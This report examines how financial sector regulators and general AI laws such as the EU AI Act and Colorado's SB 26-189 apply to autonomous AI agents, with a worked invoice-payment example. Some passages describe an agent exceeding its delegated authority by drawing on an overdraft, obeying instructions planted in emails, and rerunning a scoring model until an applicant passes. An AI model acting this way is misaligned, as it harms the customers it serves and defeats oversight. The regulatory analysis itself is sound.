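# Sector regulators and general AI laws in governing autonomous AI agents

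## AI agents and the two ways of regulating them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools, accounts or other systems. Financial firms use agents to write code, watch for fraud and answer customers, and a few let agents move money. Two kinds of rules apply to these uses. Sector regulators, which each oversee one industry such as banking, securities, housing finance or health, apply their existing rules and add guidance about agents. General AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189, regulate AI systems or automated decisions across many industries.

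Agents make both sector rules and general AI laws harder to apply in two areas, delegated authority and action lineage. Delegated authority is the permission a person or firm gives an agent to act on its behalf, and the limits on that permission. Action lineage is a record that links an agent's action to the instruction, permission, data, tools and intermediate steps that led to it. For example, an agent can pay the right supplier the right amount even though nobody authorised the payment or can explain it a month later.

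### What counts as an agent

Greg Ruppert of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as programs that plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". This distinguishes them from fixed-rule automation. For example, the software behind a standing order to pay rent on the first of the month makes no choices, because the customer and the bank settled every step beforehand.

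A chatbot generates new text each time, and a person decides what to do with it. It differs from an agent in its connections to other systems, not in its underlying language model. Once a developer links the chatbot to a bank's account systems so that it can carry out requests as well as discuss them, it becomes what Ruppert lists as a "conversational agent".

For decades, banks have used scoring models that convert an applicant's data into a number, such as the probability of default. The model risk guidance that US bank regulators revised in April 2026 defines a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, points out that an agent produces actions, and that checking whether an action was authorised, reversible and bounded differs from checking whether an estimate is accurate. The regulators left agents out of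 the guidance, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

Official usage is inconsistent, though. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, refers to a "simple rules-based agent", which Ruppert's definition would exclude. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) argues that such an agent, if it can initiate transactions, could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. This seems the better distinction for a regulator to make, because the damage software can do depends on what it can change and only loosely on how sophisticated it is.

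### One task, from instruction to record

Suppose the owner of a small building firm tells an agent to pay this week's supplier invoices and keep at least £10,000 in the account. The instruction contains a permission and a limit, but it leaves open whether the agent may pay a supplier the firm has never used before, or move money out of savings to stay above £10,000. Ruppert lists among the main risks of agents that they may exceed the authority the user gave, or the authority the user meant to give.

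The agent then plans to read the invoices, match them against orders, check the balance and schedule the payments. If the balance is too low, it may add a step of its own, such as drawing on the firm's overdraft, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns about this case, in which an agent takes an unexpected action in service of its assigned goal. Staff may struggle to spot the problem in real time, and it can compound while the agent keeps working inside the bank's systems.

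The agent carries out the plan by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as the email inbox, the accounting ledger and the payment system. It uses the results to decide what to do next. A forged invoice with a fraudster's account number enters the agent's reasoning in the same way as a real one, and so does an instruction that a criminal has written into an email. Each program may log the request, but the log usually won't include the reason for it.

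The agent also presents a credential so that the payment system can identify who is making the request. The firm's owner could give it a token that permits payments to known suppliers up to a set amount, in which case the credential itself contains part of the limit. If she hands over her own login instead, the agent can do everything she can do, and the bank cannot easily tell the two apart. Banks built their fraud and identity controls for human customers. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who said those controls do not suit software that acts as the customer.

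One of the suppliers is in Spain, so the agent passes that invoice to a second agent, which a payments company runs. The second agent receives a valid request, "pay €4,200 to this account", but not the owner's £10,000 floor, which the first agent had no reason to pass on. The evidence of what happened is split between two companies' logs.

Whether a person sees the payment before the money leaves depends on how the owner set up the agent. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes guidance for consumers from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The options it mentions include approving each transaction and letting the agent operate within preset limits. If the owner had to approve each payment, she would catch the Spanish invoice, provided the screen showed her enough to notice that it breached her limit.

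The bank's ledger shows the amount, the payee, the time and the credential used, which may well be the owner's. To find out why the balance fell to £7,000, an investigator would also need the original instruction, the plan, the invoices as the agent read them and the message to the second agent. Firms have to save these records deliberately, and even then, as Ruppert notes, multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

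A bank can close some of these gaps before it switches an agent on. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may write down in advance: who may invoke the agent, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI. These limits apply to the agent as a product, whereas the £10,000 floor applies to one customer and one task and has to be preserved at each step separately.

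### What triggers each kind of rule

A sector regulator's rules apply to a firm because of who it is or what business it does. A licensed bank owes the same duties whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent does the work. An unlicensed company comes under the same regulator if it starts an activity that needs a licence. Lawyers use the term "regulatory perimeter" for the boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not.

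Agents make that boundary easy to cross by accident. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter, an application that at first only presents financial information can come inside the perimeter when its maker adds functions such as arranging a loan or facilitating a payment. In the building firm's case, a software company could sell an invoice reader for years without a licence and then need one after a single update.

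General AI laws instead apply based on the kind of system or decision involved. The EU AI Act's main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on the system's use or on its place in a regulated product. Colorado's law covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. An agent that assesses people for loans can fall under laws of this type whether a bank or an online shop runs it. The agent that pays a builder's suppliers is probably not subject to their main requirements, however much money it moves, because it makes no decision about an individual. An agent can therefore be subject to both sector rules and general AI laws, or to neither.

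The choice of trigger also affects who answers for a failure. Under the FCA's approach, the regulated firm and its senior managers stay accountable even when an outside company supplied the AI. The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a survey covering 151 jurisdictions, found that 38% of regulators would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

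### The ladder of legal force

Knowing that a document covers AI agents is of limited use without knowing what happens to a firm that ignores it. The consequences vary a great deal, and headlines about "new rules for AI agents" tend to obscure the differences.

Statute, the law that a legislature passes, ranks highest. The EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 are statutes, as are the laws that create licences. A firm that breaks a statute faces the penalty set out in it, which can be severe. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A software company therefore risks prosecution if its agent strays into a regulated activity without either.

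A regulator makes binding rules under powers granted by statute, and it can punish a breach directly, typically with a fine, an order to compensate customers or a restriction on the firm's business. The FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, obliges firms to avoid foreseeable harm and to give customers appropriate information. The FCA did not write it for agents, but it governs how a bank explains to the building firm's owner what she has authorised. FINRA likewise treats its rules as technology-neutral, so they bind a brokerage firm whether or not it uses an agent.

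Supervisory guidance states what a regulator will look for, and a firm that departs from it has not broken a rule. US bank regulators adopted a regulation in 2021 under which they take no enforcement action for a departure from guidance alone, though the bank may still have to defend its choice to an examiner. RiskTemplate's *Regulatory Compliance* (2026), a vendor's commentary on the April model guidance, points out that unsafe and unsound practices can still bring supervisory action. So a bank whose agent loses customers' money through careless controls can face supervisory action under the statute, whatever the guidance covers. Ruppert's article on agents has even less force than guidance, since its disclaimer rules out any new requirement or any new interpretation of an old one.

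The OCC's framework of November 2026 is an examiner manual, a regulator's instructions to its own staff. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that disregards it suffers no direct consequence. Even so, Morrison Foerster tells clients that it offers insight into what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer who knows the likely questions will usually prepare answers. The framework is a month old, and its influence in practice depends on how examiners use it.

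Contract terms are hard to place on the ladder. They rank lowest for reach because they bind only the parties who agreed to them. Between those parties, they are more enforceable than guidance, because the other side can sue for damages, end the relationship or, in the mortgage business, make a lender buy back a loan. Contracts are also the main way a bank can obtain logs or security commitments from the company that supplies its agent, since that supplier may have no licence or supervisor.

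### How far regulated firms use agents

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 firms that responded answered the detailed questions on agents. About 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year.

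The headline figure overstates how much firms have delegated. The table shows the share of the 105 firms that reported each degree of autonomy. Firms could report more than one.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

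Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Firms had most widely deployed agents for office productivity and coding. The share for automated communication with customers was 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. The share for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes was at most 9%, even including plans for the coming year. The largest trading firms are equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times of 13 November.

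Worldwide figures are lower and a little older. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported in April 2026 that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, but 29% were still running pilots and only 23% had gone further. Adoption was higher among financial technology start-ups (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The British figure of 80% may be higher than the 23% partly because it is more recent and comes from a different sample, and probably also because it includes agents that only support a person's decision. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' adoption claims with caution because there is no clear definition.

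AI agents already make payments, but rarely. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, documents live deployments in payments, insurance and capital markets but does not show how common they are. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, from July 2026, still classed agentic payments as an emerging use. These findings cannot be applied to hospitals or other health providers, whose work and risks differ.

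Firms' internal controls are uneven. In the British survey, 94% of the 105 firms had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. A firm that uses a supplier's system may have a clear policy on what its agent is allowed to do and still depend on the supplier to find out what it did.

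## What general AI laws require of agents

Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's SB 26-189 has a category for AI agents. Whether either law applies to an agent depends on what the agent does and to whom. In the EU, it also depends on how the agent's maker describes it. Two agents with the same model and tools can therefore be subject to very different legal requirements.

### How the AI Act covers agents without naming them

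The Act regulates "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and work out from their input what to produce. Their outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", must be able to affect the physical or digital world. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches agents to each element. The definition allows for varying levels of autonomy, so it covers both an agent that asks before every step and one that never asks. Memory that builds up between tasks is a form of adaptiveness, and an agent that sends an email or executes a transaction influences its environment.

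The definition lists outputs, but an agent is distinguished by its actions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The objection looks weak because the words "such as" make the list illustrative, and a tool call is itself generated content that another program executes.

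According to a note by the law firm ECIJA, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed in an updated FAQ that the EU AI Act fully covers agents, even though it does not define them. However, the Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

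### Separate duties for the underlying model

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model. The Act regulates that model separately from the system around it. If a software company builds a lending agent on another company's language model, the model's developer has one set of duties, the software company has another as provider of the system, and the bank that uses the agent has a third as deployer.

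The heaviest model duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or that the Commission designates. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation. The developer of such a model must manage its risks, including those from its use in agents. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

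These duties address large-scale dangers and do little to control what a bank's agent does with a customer's money. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that only model providers must address misuse such as cyberattacks, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements. The accompanying code of practice acknowledges risks that arise when agents interact, even when no single output is harmful, but offers no guidance on reducing them.

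### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act reserves some requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU legislation listed in the Act's Annex I, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Some medical devices fall into this group.

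The other route to high-risk classification is through use. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, set out its interpretation of both routes.

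Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, judged from the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. This matters for agents because vendors often sell them as able to do almost anything. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose. For example, a bank that buys a general office agent and uses it to assess borrowers may become the provider of a high-risk system.

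Adding a person to approve the agent's output does not change the classification. The European Commission treats human oversight as something a high-risk system must have, so it cannot also be a way out of the category. There is a narrower exemption, which the Commission calls the "filter", for systems on the Annex III list that do not materially influence a decision. It covers four kinds of work:

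- narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. They can never use the filter for a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates personal aspects such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

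### Three agents under the EU list

An agent that assesses people for credit is high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, because the result often determines access to things like housing, electricity or a phone contract. The provider cannot use the filter to avoid this classification, since judging whether a person can repay means evaluating their economic situation.

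Under the draft, the credit category excludes agents that assess only companies, even where the owner's own credit backs the loan. It also excludes agents whose main purpose is to detect fraud and agents that only help applicants fill in the form. The Commission does not regard travel loans, premium credit cards or margin lending as essential services, so an agent that assesses people solely for those is also excluded. An agent that only sets the interest rate is excluded too, but one that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is covered.

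The building firm's payment agent is probably outside the list, because Annex III has no entry for moving money. The draft mentions payment services only among the services to which a credit check may control access. A payment agent would become high-risk if it also assessed whether a consumer could have a temporary overdraft to complete a purchase. The Act can therefore impose fewer duties for an agent that pays companies €10 million a day than for one that recommends whether to lend somebody €500.

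This follows from the purpose of Annex III, which targets risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A firm's financial loss is usually none of these. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that process invoices and trigger payments. They expect these agents to face data protection duties but to become high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. A payment agent could still become high-risk if its vendor sells it as an assistant for every financial task and never clearly rules out credit decisions, because the draft's approach to broadly described systems would then apply.

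The Commission expressly gives appointment scheduling as an example of a use outside the emergency-services category, so an agent that books medical appointments by offering every caller the next free slot is clearly outside it. But a system that sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients is high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis, and so is a system that a public authority uses to decide whether someone is eligible for a healthcare service. An agent that reads a description of chest pain and decides whether the caller needs to be seen today is much closer to triage, and it may also count as a medical device.

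### When several agents count as one system

Developers often divide a job among agents. A lender might use separate agents to collect documents, extract income figures, compare the figures with its lending criteria and draft a recommendation. Under the draft guidelines, all four agents form a single high-risk system because their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This applies even though collecting documents and extracting figures look like narrow procedural tasks, which the filter would normally exempt. The European Commission expressly extends this approach to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the Act's requirements by splitting a credit assessment into small enough tasks.

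The rule does not cover the builder's payment agent, even when that agent sends an invoice to a second agent at a payments company, because the purpose the two agents share is not on the list.

The draft is inconsistent about how far the rule extends. One paragraph keeps the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. Another denies it to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about influencing a decision. Read literally, the second paragraph would deny the exemption to a tool for spotting duplicate loan documents merely because the tool belongs to an agentic system. That paragraph cites an unrelated passage about natural persons for its reasoning, so the inconsistency seems more likely to come from loose drafting than from deliberate policy. The draft also leaves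 much of the question of who is responsible for agents from different companies to separate guidelines, which the Commission is still preparing.

These details could change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, and the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy. As of early December, it appears not to have adopted them. The final version will not bind courts or companies either, but Secure Privacy expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use it as their starting point, so a provider that classifies its agent differently will need to be able to explain why.

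### When the high-risk duties begin

No agent has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council of member states finally approved in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III uses, such as credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

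The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Builders of credit agents therefore know when they must comply but lack most of the detailed specifications.

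Under the draft guidelines, systems that financial institutions put into service before the high-risk rules begin do not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid requirements that would apply to the same agent launched a month later.

### Can an agent comply if its behaviour drifts?

An agent's behaviour can change after release even if nobody edits its code, because it accumulates memory and adjusts its plans in response to results. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". If they are right, some credit and recruitment agents could not lawfully enter the EU market once the duties apply.

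The argument depends on the Act's concept of "substantial modification". A provider assesses a high-risk system before release. If the system later changes in a way the assessment did not foresee, and the change affects its compliance or intended purpose, the provider has to assess it again. Suppose a lender's agent asks every applicant for three months of bank statements in January. By June it has stopped asking some of them, and it recommends refusal more often for people from one district. If the provider cannot reconstruct what changed, it cannot tell whether the June agent is still the one it assessed, or whether the January test results still hold.

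The conclusion follows only if a change in behaviour counts as a change to the system, and the Act partly supports this. Its definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and a provider can plan for adaptation in its first assessment. For example, the provider could specify that the agent may vary which documents it requests, as long as refusal and error rates stay within set limits. Drift within those limits would not be a substantial modification.

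The conclusion also depends on what "untraceable" means. It is hard to dispute if a provider has no way to notice that an agent's behaviour has changed, because the provider cannot vouch for something it does not observe. But a provider may be able to detect a change without being able to explain it. For example, it could run the same thousand test applications through the agent every week and suspend the agent when the results move outside the planned range. These tests would give an authority evidence about how the agent behaves without requiring the provider to understand the model's internal workings. They would miss drift that appears only in situations they do not cover, so the provider would also need to monitor live cases.

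The argument also assumes that the Act's requirements are strict enough for drift to breach them. Gardhouse and Oueslati give a reason to doubt this. They argue that the Act treats robustness narrowly, as technical redundancy, and neglects failures such as gradually shifting objectives. They add that its accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, which many agents' tasks do not have. If they are right, a drifting agent might pass an assessment that does not test for drift. Nannini and colleagues worked partly from draft standards dated January 2026, and the final versions could specify how much monitoring is enough.

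These objections do not refute the narrower claim that a provider unable to detect drift in a high-risk agent cannot show that the agent still complies. Adaptive agents are not unlawful in general, and the payment agent does not come under these requirements however much it drifts. Drift also matters for agents already in service when the rules begin. If it counts as a significant change in design, those agents could lose their exemption even though nobody decided to change them.

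### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, one of the first comprehensive state AI laws in the United States, but it never took effect. The governor approved its replacement on 14 May 2026, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than its predecessor but still significant for the systems it covers.

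Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The legislature repealed those provisions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It also moved away from the risk-management and impact-assessment requirements that businesses had criticised, according to another firm, Lathrop GPM. The statute no longer gives companies a defence for following a recognised AI risk framework, according to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide. Discrimination remains illegal under other Colorado laws, and the new act provides for courts to divide fault between developer and deployer.

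The remaining duties are mostly about informing people. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's uses and limits. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain its role. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. For agents, these requirements are substantially weaker than the 2024 approach, which would have pushed a lender to examine an agent's risks before relying on it. Most of the new duties concern individual decisions.

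Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. But that suit challenged the 2024 law, and Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still treats 1 January as the date compliance begins.

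### Colorado's three tests

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the main duties apply only if an agent meets three connected definitions.

The law applies to an agent only if it is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning that it processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that feeds into a decision about an individual. The law excludes calculators, databases and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. It also excludes conversational systems that give information or recommendations, if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. A chatbot that explains mortgages could qualify, but an agent that also processes the application probably could not, because it does more than give information or recommendations.

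The output must also "materially influence" a decision. It has to be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Clerical uses do not count. The phrase "non-de minimis factor" is vague, and the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 offered both a low and a high threshold for it, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A revised draft in October included a presumption about when influence is material. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the state to narrow it, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies have asked for stronger rules. A low threshold would cover many agents that only prepare a file for a loan officer.

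Finally, there must be a consequential decision, which the statute defines as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to her access to, eligibility for, or terms in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Because the definition includes the word "action", a bank cannot argue that its agent closed an account without "deciding" anything.

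Colorado's tests depend on how a deployer uses a system, while the EU's classification starts with the purpose the system's provider intended. The difference matters for general-purpose agents because customers may use them in ways their makers never planned. Colorado's financial category is also broader than the EU's. It covers an agent that assesses someone for a travel loan, because the agent influences access to a lending service, but the Commission does not consider such a loan an essential service.

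### Agent actions that escape Colorado's law

Many agent actions are not decisions about a person. Others concern a person, but the statute excludes them. The table applies the statute's definitions to common actions.

| What the agent does | Consequential decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier's invoice | No | It settles a bill and determines nobody's access to a covered service |
| Moves a firm's savings to cover a shortfall | No | It concerns the firm's own money |
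| Books a patient into the next free slot | No | The law excludes routine scheduling |
| Forwards a loan file to the right department | No | The law excludes administrative routing |
| Summarises bank statements for a loan officer, with no score or recommendation | No | The law excludes summaries for human review |
| Blocks a payment as suspected fraud | No | The law excludes fraud prevention |
| Recommends refusing a personal loan | Yes | It affects a person's access to a lending service |
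| Closes a customer's account because she rarely uses it | Probably | It ends a person's access to a financial service |

The exclusions for scheduling and routing apply only while the action does not materially influence access. An agent that repeatedly gives one group of patients the latest appointments could lose the scheduling exclusion. However, health providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act.

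The law does not cover the payment agent even when the supplier is a self-employed plumber whose name and bank details are personal data, because paying her does not determine whether she can get a loan or a bank account. Choosing which plumber to hire would be a decision about a person, but the law's employment category covers only work that could create an employer-employee relationship. Hiring a contractor for a single job would usually fall outside it.

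Consumers who use their own agents are in a similar position. If an agent misreads its owner's instruction and spends her rent money on a holiday, SB 26-189 does not entitle her to notice, explanation or review, because the agent acted for her and made no decision about her eligibility for anything. Any remedy would have to come from other law, such as the rules on unauthorised payments or her contract with the agent's supplier.

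## What bank and securities regulators expect of agents

Supervisors can examine any system a licensed bank runs, so sector rules cover the bank payment agents that mostly fall outside the EU and Colorado laws. Supervisors vary in how much they expect of the bank. In the United States, the most developed guidance on automated tools excludes agents.

### Why the US model guidance leaves agents out

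Model risk management is how banks validate, document and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, replaced the guidance that had shaped this practice since 2011. The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

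In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies discuss agents in two sentences. They exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty alone is a weak reason, since banks had already applied the 2011 guidance to machine learning when it was new to them.

A better reason is that validators can compare estimates, but not actions, with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default and 90 of them defaulted, the model is probably wrong. A validator can't make that comparison for an agent that closed a customer's account. Roval AI adds that the guidance assumes a person decides what to do with the model's output, whereas an agent often acts on the output itself. The vendor thinks the principles on roles, policies and independent audit still apply to agents.

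The exclusion can apply to only part of a system. Suppose a lending agent collects payslips, runs a conventional scoring model, compares the score with the bank's criteria and sends the applicant an offer. The guidance still covers the scoring model, but not the agent's own choices, such as which payslips to accept or whether to rerun the model with a different income figure. A validator could approve the scoring model without noticing that the agent had run it repeatedly until the applicant passed.

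The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are unusually widespread or complex.

The American Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the change. A commentary in American Banker agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models had slowed careful deployment. But it criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it, and predicts that examiners will still ask about agents.

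### What still applies to a bank's agent

The exclusion did not change any statute. Newsroom America reports that the OCC expects a bank to operate safely, soundly and lawfully whether or not the technology is new. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, and a bank cannot satisfy it by replying that an agent made the choice. The agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers also remains relevant to a bank that buys its agent from a vendor. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, advises banks to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote" that contains the exclusion.

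It is less clear how hard an examiner can press a bank that manages its agents badly. The agencies say in the April bulletin that a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisory criticism is the step before enforcement, in which examiners tell a bank to correct a weakness.

Examiners can still act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", but the OCC and the FDIC have now defined that term. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) announced a uniform definition on 27 August, intended to focus examiners on material financial risks and compliance with the law. The agencies' October 2025 proposal, which the final rule modified in some respects, limited the term to imprudent practices that materially harm a bank's finances, or probably will, or that threaten the deposit insurance fund. Under such a definition,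 if an agent at a large bank overcharged 3,000 customers by $40 each, the practice would probably not qualify, because a loss of $120,000 would not endanger the bank. The examiner would have to show that the bank broke a specific law, such as a consumer protection statute.

This has become a political dispute. *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (Law360) reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion of agents. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, however, argued in July for a lighter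 touch on low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the agencies can apply a light touch to an agent that summarises meetings and still closely scrutinise one that moves deposits, provided they retain the power to do so.

In April, the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for evidence, on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC repeated the plan in its spring risk report. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the answers may inform future supervisory expectations. The request was still planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

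In the same spring report, the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, in which they kept human oversight within the workflow and focused on productivity and customer service, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). This endorsed current practice but gave little help to a bank that wanted to go further.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

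The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading to anyone who knows the term from debates about AI that surpasses humans. Following an executive order from the autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Examiners cannot classify a system by its promise, so in practice the existing statutory definition determines what counts as SI, and it covers even an ordinary fraud model.

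The OCC says in a footnote that the April guidance still applies to conventional models and that the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems. It also discloses that it prepared the framework with help from SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

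| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
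| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

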